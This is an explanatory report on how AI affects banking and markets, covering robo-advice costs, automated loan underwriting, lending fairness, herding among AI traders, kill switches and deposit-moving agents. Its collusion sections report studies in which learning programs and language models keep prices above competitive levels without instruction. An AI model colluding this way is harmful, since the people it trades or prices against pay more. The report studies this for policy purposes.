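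Recent figures from two consultancies that sell advice to banks are mixed on whether the industry passes its savings on to customers. BCG (2026) reports that shareholders in financial institutions earned more in 2025 than those in any other industry, and it attributes most of the recent rise in profitability to higher income and contained costs. This suggests that the sector isn't passing on all its savings, though we can learn little from it about how much AI contributed. McKinsey's *Global Banking Annual Review 2026* (2026) estimates that mature financial technology firms have taken 17% of the industry's revenues by one measure, which should push prices down.

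AI suppliers can also take a share of the gains. LLRX's *AI in Finance and Banking, June 30, 2026* (2026) summarises an *American Banker* article reporting that AI became much more expensive to use after suppliers switched from subscriptions to charging by the token, a small unit of text that a model processes. An expert quoted in the article warned that token costs can cancel a bank's productivity gains. Royal Bank of Canada's token use rose by 500% in a year, though its bill need not have risen as fast, because the price per token can also change.

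### Advice for smaller savers

The case that customers benefit is clearest in investment advice. Philippon separates the cost of setting up an advisory business from the cost of serving each additional client. A human adviser needs little software but spends many hours on each client, while an automated adviser is expensive to build but costs almost nothing per extra client.

In his model, the client pays a flat fee φ that covers the cost of serving them, plus a percentage fee f on their wealth. If advice raises the yearly return by g, it is worth buying for anyone whose wealth exceeds

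φ / (g − f).

Suppose a human adviser charges each client a flat fee of £1,000 plus 0.5% of the amount invested, and the advice adds 1.5 percentage points to the return. The advice is then worth buying only for people with more than £100,000 to invest. If software cuts the flat fee to £50, the threshold falls to £5,000. High set-up costs might leave fewer firms in the market, and these could charge more, but even a percentage fee of 1% would raise the threshold only to £10,000. Richer clients would also pay most of the fees that cover the cost of building the software.

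All this assumes that the software's advice is as good as the adviser's and that people will follow it. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), a field experiment on AI-based investment advice, found that clients benefit from human involvement largely because a person makes the advice more emotionally appealing. If clients need a person's reassurance before they act, firms will have to keep some advisers, and the threshold will fall less.

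### An experiment with two million loan applications

In 2013 one of the ten largest car lenders in the United States introduced a system that could underwrite loans without people, and ran it alongside its human underwriters. Each application had a 50% chance of going to the machine, which allowed Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021) to study the change as a randomised experiment in *Rise of the Machines*. About 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships led to roughly 140,000 loans.

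The machine's loans were 10.2% more profitable than those underwritten by people, with a profit rate of about 29% instead of 26.4%. They were also 1.6 percentage points less likely to default, a relative improvement of 6.8%. These two default figures imply that almost a quarter of the loans underwritten by people defaulted, so the result concerns unusually risky borrowers. Better underwriting made money for the lender in this case, but borrowers paid more. The machine's loans carried interest rates 0.44 percentage points higher, which adds about $66 in the first year on a $15,000 loan. A gap of about 0.29 points remained after controlling for differences in the borrowers, cars and loan terms.

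It is harder to say whether applicants as a group were better off. Only about 7% of applications became loans with this lender, and its underwriters had to bid for them, so many applicants presumably borrowed elsewhere. The higher profit per loan and lower defaults could have come from refusing more people or from serving more people well.

Much of the machine's advantage appeared where human underwriters had reason to bend the rules. For high-risk borrowers, the lender restricted loans above 125% of the car's value. Underwriters approved an unusual number of loans just below this limit, to riskier borrowers and at lower interest rates, which helped them win the business. After three years, the machine's loans in this range had a default rate 8 percentage points (38%) lower than those approved by humans. Part of the gain came from removing a conflict of interest, and changing the limit or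 how underwriters were rewarded might have achieved some of it without automation.

The 2025 version of *Rise of the Machines* adds that people and the machine did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. On riskier and more complex loans, human performance declined sharply while the machine's stayed fairly stable. This weakens the case for automating the easy loans and sending the difficult ones to a loan officer.

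However, the experiment compared people with a machine, and a loan officer who can see the machine's proposal may do better than either alone. Jansen and colleagues cite a study in which human discretion slightly improved on machine recommendations. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports on another field experiment in lending, from Arizona State University, which suggests that fully trusting AI may not be the best strategy.

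Such teamwork is difficult to measure. *The value of Man in AI and Man* (2026), on small-business lending, compares the profit from loan officers' decisions with the profit that the AI's recommendations would have earned. Nobody observes the second figure, so the calculation assumes that borrowers would have been about equally likely to default under either decision. But a larger loan or a higher interest rate can push a struggling business into default. Random assignment, as at the car lender, avoids that assumption.

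### Winners and losers among borrowers

More accurate predictions help some borrowers and hurt others. Suppose an old model puts two bakeries at a 6% risk of default. With the same cost of funds and the same loss on default as before, each would pay about £3,230 in interest on a £40,000 loan. A better model puts one at 3% and the other at 9%, so the first would now pay about £2,390 and the second about £4,130. If the loan buys an oven that adds £3,000 to profit before interest, neither bakery would have borrowed at the old price, but the first now will, so total lending rises.

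*Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) examines how such gains are distributed across racial groups. It compares predictions of US mortgage defaults from traditional models and from machine learning, and finds that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the new method. A more flexible model could cause this by finding real relationships that a simpler one misses, such as a combination of income and debt that is especially risky. It could also reconstruct a borrower's race from other data, even though race is not among its inputs. The paper attributes the wider differences in interest rates mainly to the newly found relationships, so removing race and its obvious stand-ins from the data would leave most of the effect in place.

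Philippon's model shows why reconstructing the group matters all the same. Let one group have an average default risk of 8% and another 4%, and let a lender see only a noisy signal of each person's risk. If it knows the group, it will pull each estimate towards the group's average. The weight on that average is

noise variance / (noise variance + variance of risk within the group).

If the two variances are equal, the weight is one half, and two people from different groups with identical true risk get estimates that differ by 2 percentage points on average. A signal with a quarter of the noise variance shrinks the gap to 0.8 points. If the lender cannot tell the groups apart, the gap disappears, but everyone's estimates become less accurate. New data can therefore reduce unfairness by improving the signal, or increase it by revealing which group a borrower belongs to.

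A lender that ignores which group a borrower belongs to can still misprice its loans. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of a US financial technology lender, compared predicted risk with actual defaults. The lender's model was accurate for men but slightly overestimated the risk of women, who defaulted less often than men paying the same interest rate. Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers at the same rate. One explanation discussed in the audit is that the variables a lender may legally use don't capture everything that matters for default. By this test, women paid too much for their risk and Black borrowers too little, but a test that compares average interest rates could suggest the opposite. Regulators could repeat the audit elsewhere, because interest rates and defaults are usually on record.

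Online lending may reduce discrimination more in loan approvals than in interest rates. According to Philippon, research on US mortgages found that online lenders charged minorities higher rates, as face-to-face lenders did, but discriminated much less when deciding whom to accept. Where the law entitles a refused applicant to an explanation, a lender also needs to know why its model rejected the application.

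### Jobs in finance

If finance becomes cheaper because it needs less labour, some finance workers will lose work unless the volume of business grows. So far there is clearer evidence of slower hiring than of mass dismissals. Barr cites a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in which firms planned to retrain staff and expected few widespread layoffs, but also reported that AI had led them to hire fewer people. The survey included firms outside finance, and other causes may have contributed to weak hiring.

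Employers are also asking for different skills. Barr says that about one in ten job advertisements in finance mentioned AI, compared with one in twenty across the economy. These advertisements show where firms want to expand, but not how many clerks or analysts they have stopped looking for.

A hiring slowdown affects newcomers most, and it is easy to overlook because nobody loses a job. For a bank, it also adds to the loss of skills that makes delegation to AI hard to reverse.

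### Two scenarios for the wider economy

AI in other industries could affect banks more than AI inside them. Aldasoro and colleagues describe two extremes, with many possibilities in between.

In the optimistic scenario, AI raises productivity moderately and without much disruption. Output, consumption and investment grow, so households, companies and governments can service their debts more easily. Inflation may fall at first if people don't fully anticipate the gains, which would help central banks, but higher demand later pushes it up. Some workers still change jobs and some borrowers still default, but banks can cope.

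In the disruptive scenario, AI agents can do virtually all human tasks. Wages fall relative to the returns on capital, and many households cannot repay their loans. Existing companies lose revenue to new ones built around AI, and they also default. Very fast growth could raise interest rates as much as tenfold. Governments lose income tax just as doubts about their debts are growing, and countries without advanced AI fall behind. Political unrest could make all of this worse.

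Aldasoro and colleagues cite the 1920s as a precedent, when the mechanisation of farming displaced more than 10% of the US workforce from agriculture and led to widespread mortgage defaults. The example shows how job losses can cause losses at banks, but mechanisation explains only part of the defaults, because falling crop prices after the First World War also ruined many farmers.

Automated underwriting could make banks more vulnerable in the disruptive scenario. A model trained on decades of data in which accountants repaid their mortgages will keep offering them low rates until enough of them have defaulted to change its estimates. The car-loan experiment offers little reassurance, because it compared people and machines in the same economy and did not test either during a collapse in white-collar wages.

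In 2024, Aldasoro and colleagues saw no sign of large-scale disruption in the data. In November 2025, Barr still found it hard to predict whether AI would bring gradual change or a revolution. The weaker hiring he described fits the early stages of either. His outlook for prices was more hopeful than the one in the optimistic scenario, since AI investment could allow faster growth without adding to inflation over the longer term.

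Barr also described a danger that neither scenario includes. Companies were planning about $3 trillion of new data centre capacity, and if demand for AI falls short of it, the AI sector will suffer losses. Lenders that financed the data centres could then lose money even if AI has displaced hardly any workers.

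## What happens to prices when many traders are AI systems

If AI disappoints, how much lenders and investors lose will depend partly on how many owners of AI shares sell at once. AI-related shares fell sharply after the US midterm elections of November 2026. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026), some hedge funds, which often trade with borrowed money, deepened the fall by selling to reduce their debts. The record does not attribute this to AI traders. If AI systems come to make many trading decisions, such selling could become more or less common, depending on how similar the systems are and what their owners tell them to do.

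Herding means that many market participants take the same side of a trade at the same time. AI traders could also cause a less visible harm, algorithmic collusion, in which learning systems stop competing, with or without any agreement, and their prices or trades therefore yield profits above the competitive level.

Both concerns are mostly about the future. In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) told a central banking conference that trading firms still use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. The evidence therefore comes from older kinds of automated trading, laboratory experiments and simulations.

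### A hundred traders who think alike

Suppose N traders each place one order a day in the same share. Purchases count as positive and sales as negative, the orders average zero, and each has a standard deviation σ of £1 million. If any two traders' orders have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the total is

N·σ²·(1 + (N−1)ρ).

The formula adds the N traders' own variances to the N(N−1) covariances between them, each of which equals ρσ². With 100 unconnected traders, ρ is 0 and the standard deviation of the total is £10 million, because most purchases and sales cancel out. With ρ at 0.3, the variance is 30.7 times as large and the standard deviation is about £55 million. The market then has to absorb more than five times as much on a typical day, even though no trader has placed a bigger order.

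Adding traders doesn't solve this, because the variance of the average order, σ²(ρ + (1−ρ)/N), never falls below ρσ². At a correlation of 0.3, the average order of 100 traders has a standard deviation of about £554,000, and that of 1,000 traders about £548,000. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) derives a similar floor for AI agents built on one underlying model, because the risk from the shared model remains however many agents there are. The paper's numbers are illustrative, so they don't establish how high the floor is in any real market.

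Correlated orders can be useful. If a company admits to fraud, everyone should sell, and a rapid fall brings the price closer to what the shares are worth. Correlated orders are harmful when traders share a mistake or all sell for a reason unrelated to the company, such as a need for cash.

### How a fall feeds on itself

Large sales lower the price, and a lower price can force or persuade others to sell. Let s be the first fall and k the further fall that each unit of fall provokes. The first fall leads to a second of ks, then a third of k²s, and so on. As long as k is below 1, the total comes to

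s / (1 − k).

A first fall of 2% grows to only 2.5% if k is 0.2, but to 10% if k is 0.8.

An example with borrowed money shows where k comes from. A fund has £100 million of its own money, borrows another £100 million and holds £200 million of shares. It has promised its investors to keep its holdings at twice its own money. If the shares fall by 5%, they are worth £190 million and the fund's own money shrinks to £90 million. It may now hold only £180 million of shares, so it sells £10 million. If sales of that size push the price down by another 1%, k is 1% divided by 5%, or 0.2. If four such funds own the same shares, they sell £40 million in total, the price falls by another 4%, and k is 0.8. A fifth fund would raise k to 1, and the price would keep falling until somebody else decided to buy.

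Real markets are less mechanical because buyers looking for low prices usually step in sooner. But the Bank's November record describes this kind of selling in South Korea, where funds that promise a multiple of the market's return had amplified falls in share prices.

AI could raise k even without borrowing. Aldridge, An and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, explain that developers often reward a trading system for its return divided by volatility (how much prices swing), so the system learns to hold less when volatility rises. If volatility doubles, a system that keeps its risk constant halves its position, and when many systems do this together, their sales cause more volatility. A system that compares the price with an estimate of the company's value would instead buy as prices fall. The effect therefore depends on which goals firms give their systems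 and how many firms choose the same one.

Small changes in k matter most when k is already high. Raising k from 0.2 to 0.3 increases the total fall from 1.25 to 1.43 times the first fall, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the total fall from five to ten times the first.

### The quant losses of August 2007

In the week of 6 August 2007, several hedge funds that chose shares by computer suffered extraordinary losses. The funds bought shares that their models rated as cheap and bet against those rated as expensive, so that moves in the whole market would largely cancel out. In *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (2007), Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo reconstructed the week by simulating a simple strategy that buys recent losers and bets against recent winners. It lost 1.2% on the Tuesday, 2.8% on the Wednesday and 2.9% on the Thursday, then gained 5.9% on the Friday. A fund whose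 positions were four times as large relative to its capital would have lost about a quarter of its money in the first three of those days, and would have missed the rebound if it had cut its positions on Thursday evening.

Khandani and Lo proposed that one or more large funds had to sell quickly, perhaps to meet demands from lenders. In their account, the sales caused losses at other funds with similar portfolios, which then hit their own loss limits and sold too. If they are right, both mechanisms were at work, because similar models led separate firms into the same shares and borrowing turned the first losses into further sales. The evidence is indirect, since they inferred the forced sale from the pattern of losses and the quick recovery.

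A follow-up study in 2011 gave a more complicated account. Funds had been reducing such positions since July, and from 8 August market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell all day, temporarily withdrew. On this account, a shortage of buyers caused some of the damage, and more variety among the funds would have prevented only part of it.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, below the previous day's close. The two US market regulators published a joint report that September, and its account of the crash begins with an automated sale by an investment fund company. At 2:32 pm, the company's program began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The company had set it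 to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and soon began trading them among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. This made the market look busy, so the program sold faster. The program's designers had probably not foreseen this feedback, which ran through trading volume rather than price.

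The futures price fell by more than 5% in under five minutes. Then the exchange's automatic safeguard stopped trading in the contract for five seconds, and the price began to recover. Many individual shares kept falling for a few more minutes. Over 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from the prices moments before, some at a penny a share. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

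The futures exchange disputed this account, objecting that the fund's order was only 1.3% of the day's volume in the contract and that the market was already under pressure. Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues found in *The Flash Crash* (2017) that the high-frequency traders did not change how they traded when prices fell, which suggests that they worsened the crash but did not start it. In 2015 US prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the next year to fraud and to placing such orders, but it remains doubtful how much he contributed to the crash.

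The feedback formula helps explain why such disputes are hard to settle. A 10% fall could come from a first shock of 2% with k at 0.8, or from one of 8% with k at 0.2, so people who see only the total can blame either the first seller or the market's reaction. None of the programs involved in 2007 or 2010 was a language model, and most followed fairly simple rules. The two episodes therefore show that automated traders can amplify a shock, but not whether newer AI would do so more often.

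### Language models in the laboratory

Economists often use "herding" more narrowly, to mean ignoring one's own information to follow others. *AI in Information Cascades* (Wang 2026) illustrates this with financial analysts who decide one after another whether to recommend a share. The share is equally likely to be good or bad, and each analyst receives a private signal that is right 70% of the time. If the first two analysts get good signals and recommend buying, the probability that the share is good rises to 84.5%. A third analyst with a bad signal still puts it at 70% and recommends buying. Every later analyst also recommends buying, whatever their signal, so their recommendations add no new information.

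In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve working paper, Hansen and Lee (2025) tested whether language models behave this way. They repeated a 2009 experiment by Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino, in which 32 finance professionals traded an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each trader saw the price, the earlier trades and a private signal that was right 70% of the time. Hansen and Lee gave the same instructions to four models from Anthropic, Meta and Amazon.

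In the basic version, the price quickly reflects the information in earlier trades, so a trader does best to follow their own signal. The professionals did so in 46% of decisions and the models in 61%. The models varied widely, with Meta's Llama 3 following its signal in 98% of decisions and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in only 37%. When the models ignored their signals but still traded, they traded against the crowd.

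In another version, the price reacts slowly and traders can profit by following the crowd. Here the professionals followed their signals in 51% of decisions and the models in 97%. The models' rate was so high partly because they overlooked useful information. In one round, the price stood at 62 after four purchases, one sale and one decision not to trade. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored these trades and calculated that the asset was worth 70 if its signal was good and 30 if it was bad, so it would buy on a good signal and sell on a bad one. But three more purchases than sales put the odds of a high value at about 11.5 to 1. A bad signal cuts those odds to about 5 to 1, which still makes the asset worth 83 on average, so the model should have bought whatever its signal.

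Hansen and Lee then gave the models guidance on how to maximise profit, as a stand-in for the tuning that a trading firm would probably do. In slides presented in June 2026, Hansen and Lee (2026) report the results for this version of the experiment:

| Decision | Professionals | Models | Models guided to maximise profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the private signal | 50.9% | 97.4% | 18.7% |
| Followed the crowd when it paid | 4.1% | 0% | 47.4% |
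| Followed the crowd when it did not pay | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Traded against the crowd whatever the signal | 2.4% | 0% | 6.6% |

The remaining decisions include not trading at all and following only one of the two possible signals. Guidance raised the average expected payoff from 3.80 to 14.95, so a firm would have good reason to provide it. The guided models herded far more than the professionals did, but they took only about 58% of their opportunities to herd profitably, and in that sense the 2025 paper is right to describe them as still reluctant to herd. The paper's reassuring main finding therefore applies less to trading firms that tune their systems for profit than to people who ask a chatbot for investment advice.

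Another test suggests that the models respond to more than the information in their signals. When green stood for good news and red for bad, they followed their signals in 99% of decisions. When Hansen and Lee swapped the colours, this dropped to 51%, and in 25% of decisions the models bought on bad news or sold on good. All four models are well behind those available in late 2026.

Other market experiments found similar results, with some exceptions. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) tested language models in a type of market where people tend to produce bubbles and crashes. The models mostly kept prices near the asset's true value, but their final portfolios were more alike than those of humans. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found that AI traders' decisions, like people's, were influenced by the price they had originally paid, although it should be irrelevant. *Machine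 Spirits* (2026) found that models differ widely in how they trade, and suggests that AI traders looked stabilising in earlier experiments because those experiments included too few kinds of agent.

The instructions given to AI traders also affect prices. Alejandro Lopez-Lira built a simulated stock market with a working order book for *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025). He told some models to act as value investors, who look for cheap shares, and others as momentum traders, who buy what has been rising, or as market makers. The models kept to their roles, and the market produced bubbles as well as sensible prices. He warns that similar prompts can lead agents to act alike and so affect stability. If an investment app gives the same hidden instructions to the agents trading for a thousand customers, those customers could all become momentum traders without knowing it.

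### Why sensible copies can make the same mistake

In the Federal Reserve experiment, each trader received a separate signal. If the asset is worth 100, about 70 of 100 traders who follow their signals will buy and 30 will sell. But suppose all 100 get their signal by asking the same model to read the same news. If the model is right 70% of the time, all 100 will trade correctly 70% of the time and incorrectly the other 30%. They make the same trade because each follows the best information available, not because they copy each other.

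In practice, traders would share only part of their error. Let each trader's estimate of a share's value be the true value plus an error m that comes from the shared model and an error e that is the trader's own. If these errors are independent, the correlation between two traders' total errors is

variance of m / (variance of m + variance of e).

If the shared part accounts for 30% of the variance in each trader's error, the correlation between any two traders' errors is 0.3. If orders move in line with the errors, this is the earlier example, in which the total order of a hundred traders was more than five times as variable as it would have been if their orders were independent.

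Some evidence suggests that the shared part exists. Institutional Investor reports a finding from the National Bureau of Economic Research that leading language models put an average of 41% of their model portfolios into semiconductor shares, and favoured companies with almost ten times as much news coverage as the average. If many investors followed such advice, they would own the same shares and could lose money on the same day. The study tested what models recommend, which may differ from what people buy.

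Companies can reduce the overlap by using their own data, different instructions and different time horizons. Hansen and Lee suggest that AI could make reactions to news more varied, because models rely heavily on private information. This would require investors to have different private information. A hedge fund with its own satellite pictures of car parks may well have some, but a saver who asks a popular chatbot what to buy has very little.

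Agents that start out different can also become similar by interacting. Nagaraj and Lee show that agents which defer more to one another under stress acquire a common risk even without a common shock. Outside finance, PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* reports that models which answered simple visual questions perfectly on their own began to give wrong answers once they were told that a group had done so. This contrasts with the models' resistance to influence in the trading experiment, and suggests that conformity depends heavily on how models learn what others are doing.

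### When trading systems stop competing

Market makers earn money by buying at one price and selling at a slightly higher one. When two of them compete, each narrows this gap to win business, so pension funds and other investors pay less to trade. The two market makers would earn more if both kept the gap wide.

Economists measure how far competition has broken down with an index:

(observed profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

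Suppose two market makers would each earn £2 million a month under full competition and £6 million if they acted as a single monopolist. If each earns £5 million, the index is (5 − 2) / (6 − 2) = 0.75, so they have captured three quarters of the possible gain from not competing. A researcher running a simulation knows all three figures, but anyone studying a real market has to estimate the competitive and monopoly profits. If the risks of the business mean that even a competitive firm must earn £4 million, the same £5 million profit gives an index of only 0.5.

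The best-known experiment is *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), by Emilio Calvano and colleagues. Two simulated companies set prices using Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps a running estimate of how much each action will earn in each situation. The program usually takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes tries one at random, and it updates the estimate after each result. The programs received the previous round's prices but could not communicate, and nobody programmed them to collude. In most settings, their profits ended up 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

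To find out how the programs kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price. The other cut its price in response, and over the next few rounds both prices went back up. The programs had learned to punish price cuts, which made cutting unprofitable. Adding companies weakened the effect but did not end it. The index fell from about 0.85 with two companies to 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four.

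### Collusion by intelligence and by stupidity

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated financial markets in which several AI traders know something about an asset's true value. Aggressive trading pushes the price towards that value and competes away the traders' profits. If they all hold back, the price stays wrong for longer and each of them earns more, at the expense of the people they trade with. The AI traders learned to hold back without communicating, in two different ways.

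Dou and colleagues call one route to collusion "artificial intelligence". Each trader trades cautiously as long as the others seem to be doing the same, and trades aggressively for a while if the price suggests that one of them has stopped. The threat of aggressive trading works only when the price is a fairly clear sign of what the others did. When there is a lot of random trading, traders can't tell whether a price change came from someone abandoning the strategy or from chance.

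The other route, "artificial stupidity", does not depend on threats. Suppose a cautious order always earns £10, while an aggressive order is equally likely to earn £44 or lose £20. The aggressive order is better on average, earning £12. But a program that loses £20 on its first aggressive order may rate the strategy poorly and rarely try it again. A program that wins keeps placing aggressive orders, which gives it many more chances to have a run of losses. Over time, the programs abandon too many good aggressive strategies, and because they all learn with the same bias, they all become cautious. Randomness makes this more likely, so it can happen in noisy markets where threats would fail.

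Either way, prices are less informative about what assets are worth, which also affects businesses outside trading. For example, a manufacturer deciding whether to issue new shares relies on its share price, which informed traders have an interest in keeping inaccurate.

Language models can reach high prices quickly. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had models set prices against each other for 300 rounds. The models soon charged well above the competitive level, although their instructions did not mention collusion. Small changes in the wording of the instructions had a large effect on prices. Models told to avoid anything that might undermine long-run profit charged more than models reminded that lower prices usually sell more. The models' written plans and further tests suggested that they kept prices high partly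 to avoid a price war.

### How realistic is it?

The programs in the 2020 experiment needed an average of about 850,000 rounds before their behavior stabilized. A shop that changes its prices once a day would take more than 2,300 years to complete that many rounds. The time needed is a serious objection for shops but a weaker one for financial markets, where a program that revises its quotes every second would finish in about 36 trading days. But it would lose money while learning, and market conditions would change in the meantime.

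Calvano and colleagues reply that companies can train programs in a simulation before using them. This leaves open whether programs that rivals trained separately, with different methods, would still collude when competing in the same market. Language models have much less to learn, because their training data already includes information about price wars. Fish and colleagues' experiments took hundreds of rounds rather than hundreds of thousands.

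Other critics doubt that the programs collude at all. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin argued in 2023 that prices in such experiments stay high because the programs explore too little, not because they are sophisticated. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found that prices depend heavily on the program's design. Prices came close to the competitive level when a program also calculated what it would have earned at other prices and learned from that. These results weaken the claim that collusion is a natural result of learning, but customers pay the same high price whether it comes from sophisticated software or poor exploration. Dou and colleagues agree that poor exploration can keep prices high, and treat it as a cause of collusion in its own right.

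The simulations also tend to use a few near-identical programs in a stable market. Real markets have new entrants, human traders and firms with very different costs, any of whom can profit by undercutting a group that avoids competing on price. But people have kept up such arrangements in real markets too. William Christie and Paul Schultz found in 1994 that for 70 of 100 heavily traded shares on the Nasdaq exchange, dealers almost never used half of the available price steps, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide.

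The closest thing to evidence from everyday business comes from German petrol stations. Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that profit margins rose after stations adopted pricing software, but in places with two or three stations, margins rose only when all of them had adopted it, as one would expect if the software had weakened competition. However, the researchers had to infer from changes in pricing patterns which stations used the software, and petrol is much simpler than most financial products.

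Officials were still warning in late 2026 that AI traders could collude. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, had warned in 2024 that they could do so in ways that evade detection, according to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*. He raised collusion again in November 2026, as Jakubowski (2026) reported in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve also listed it among the risks of AI in markets that month, CNA reported. Adrian (2026) expects regulators to struggle to spot collusion because strategies can change quickly and are hard to follow in real time. These warnings are about what could happen, and the evidence for them still comes mainly from simulations.

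### Circuit breakers for AI trading

A circuit breaker is a rule that pauses trading after a large price move. In the United States, a fall of 7% in the S&P 500 stops the whole stock market for 15 minutes, unless it comes late in the day. A kill switch usually shuts down only one firm's or one program's trading.

In her June 2026 speech, Breeden asked whether AI trading needs safeguards like these to limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. She presented this as a question to study, along with whether AI agents' objectives could include public policy aims. The Bank of England was already working with the Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements to find out which design features make agents herd. The Bank's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) shows that the committee had asked for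 more work on agents in payments and markets.

In the autumn, the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation, according to Popowicz's *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (2026). In November the committee considered how agents could affect markets when many of them respond to similar information, Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reported. But the policy actions at the top of the record of its November meeting did not include a circuit breaker for AI.

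If the first fall is 2% and k in the feedback formula is 0.8, prices fall by about 4.9% in the first three rounds and by another 5.1% in the rounds that follow. A pause in trading after the third round may prevent most of that second fall if other investors use the time to look at the price and decide to buy. This is roughly what happened in 2010, when a five-second pause was enough. If the funds still have to repay their lenders when trading resumes, the pause only delays their sales.

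A trading halt can speed up selling, because traders rush to sell before it starts. China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016 that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. It closed the market twice in the first four trading days, the second time after less than half an hour of trading, and the authorities then suspended it. AI agents that learn from past data could become very good at predicting halts.

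A circuit breaker aimed only at AI would raise two further problems. The exchange would have to know which orders come from AI agents, which is hard when a person may have approved some orders and older programs may have placed others. And if the agents are doing most of the buying, switching them off would remove buyers when they are most needed. A general pause avoids both problems but also stops people who have done nothing wrong. Adrian notes that circuit breakers and kill switches may be less effective in private or fragmented markets, where there is no single place to stop trading.

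Nagaraj and Lee are more pessimistic. In their model, monitoring and emergency stops cannot reduce the risk of irreversible harm. Only steps taken beforehand can, such as limiting how many firms depend on one AI model. This follows from their assumption that no review can catch an irreversible action in time. Many bad trades can be reversed, as the cancelled trades of 2010 show, but if they bankrupt a fund, the bankruptcy may be impossible to undo. Requiring firms to use different AI models to prevent herding would force some firms to use a worse one, and the models might still learn from much the same news.

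## AI agents that move household and company money

Nearly all households keep money in a bank, often at an interest rate well below what they could get elsewhere, and banks depend on this cheap funding. If AI agents start to move the money automatically to accounts with better rates, savers will earn more and banks will pay more for their funding. A bank in trouble may also have only hours to find cash, because agents could withdraw deposits that quickly.

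### What banks earn from customers who stay put

A saver with £5,000 in an account that pays 1% would earn £150 a year more at 4%. To get it, she has to compare accounts, prove her identity to a new bank and watch for the day when the new rate drops. Moving pays in the first year if

balance × rate gap > cost of moving.

If she values her time and trouble at £200, the gap has to exceed 4 percentage points for moving to be worthwhile, so she stays. If an agent does the work for £1, the gap only has to exceed 0.02 points. Chia Der Jiun, head of the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, expects agents to move money faster "for smaller differences in benefits and incentives" (Tan, 2026, *MAS flags risks of using AI agents in digital-asset trading*).

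The instructions could be simple. McKinsey's *The end of inertia* gives the example of a customer who tells an agent to keep $1,000 in her current account, move the rest to a high-yield savings account and top up the current account if it falls below $500. Large companies already employ treasurers to manage cash this way, since a company that leaves £2 million at 1% instead of 4% loses about £164 a night in interest. Agents could do the same work for firms as small as a bakery.

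Suppose a bank has £100 billion of deposits and pays 1% on them while the market pays 4%. It spends £1 billion a year on interest instead of £4 billion. Part of the £3 billion difference pays for branches, payment systems and free current accounts, so not all of it is profit. Now suppose the owners of 30% of the deposits let agents move their money.

| What the bank does | Yearly interest cost | Increase |
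|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | £1.0 billion | – |
| Lets £30 billion go and borrows the same sum in the market at 4% | £1.9 billion | £0.9 billion |
| Offers a separate 4% account, which only the customers with agents use | £1.9 billion | £0.9 billion |
| Pays all depositors 4% | £4.0 billion | £3.0 billion |

The bank has a strong incentive to leave the ordinary rate at 1%. Customers without agents then keep earning £2.1 billion a year less than they could, and they may lose more if the bank starts charging for current accounts.

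### Loans, money funds and stablecoins

Suppose the bank has lent out £80 billion and keeps the other £20 billion in liquid assets. To recover £0.9 billion from borrowers, it would have to raise its loan rates by 1.1 percentage points, which would add £450 a year to the cost of the bakery's £40,000 loan. It may not be able to do this, because the bakery's rate was already based on a 4% cost of funds, the market rate, and a competitor that still prices loans that way would win the business. In that case the bank's shareholders bear the cost. Lending could still shrink, because banks build much of the capital behind new loans from retained profits. A small bank that cannot easily borrow in the market is worse off, since it has to replace the £30 billion some other way or stop renewing loans.

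Long fixed-rate loans also become riskier for lenders when deposit rates follow the market. If the market rate rises to 6%, annual interest on the £30 billion of deposits rises by £0.6 billion, while borrowers with five-year fixed rates pay no more than before.

Much of the money would probably go to money market funds, which pool savings and invest them in short-term government debt and short loans to banks and companies. The money would stay in the banking system. If a fund buys a government bond from an insurer, the insurer gets a new deposit, and if the fund lends to the bank directly, the bank gets its £30 billion back at 4% interest. But the bank then owes the money to a few fund managers instead of many households, and those managers can all decline to renew their loans on the same morning.

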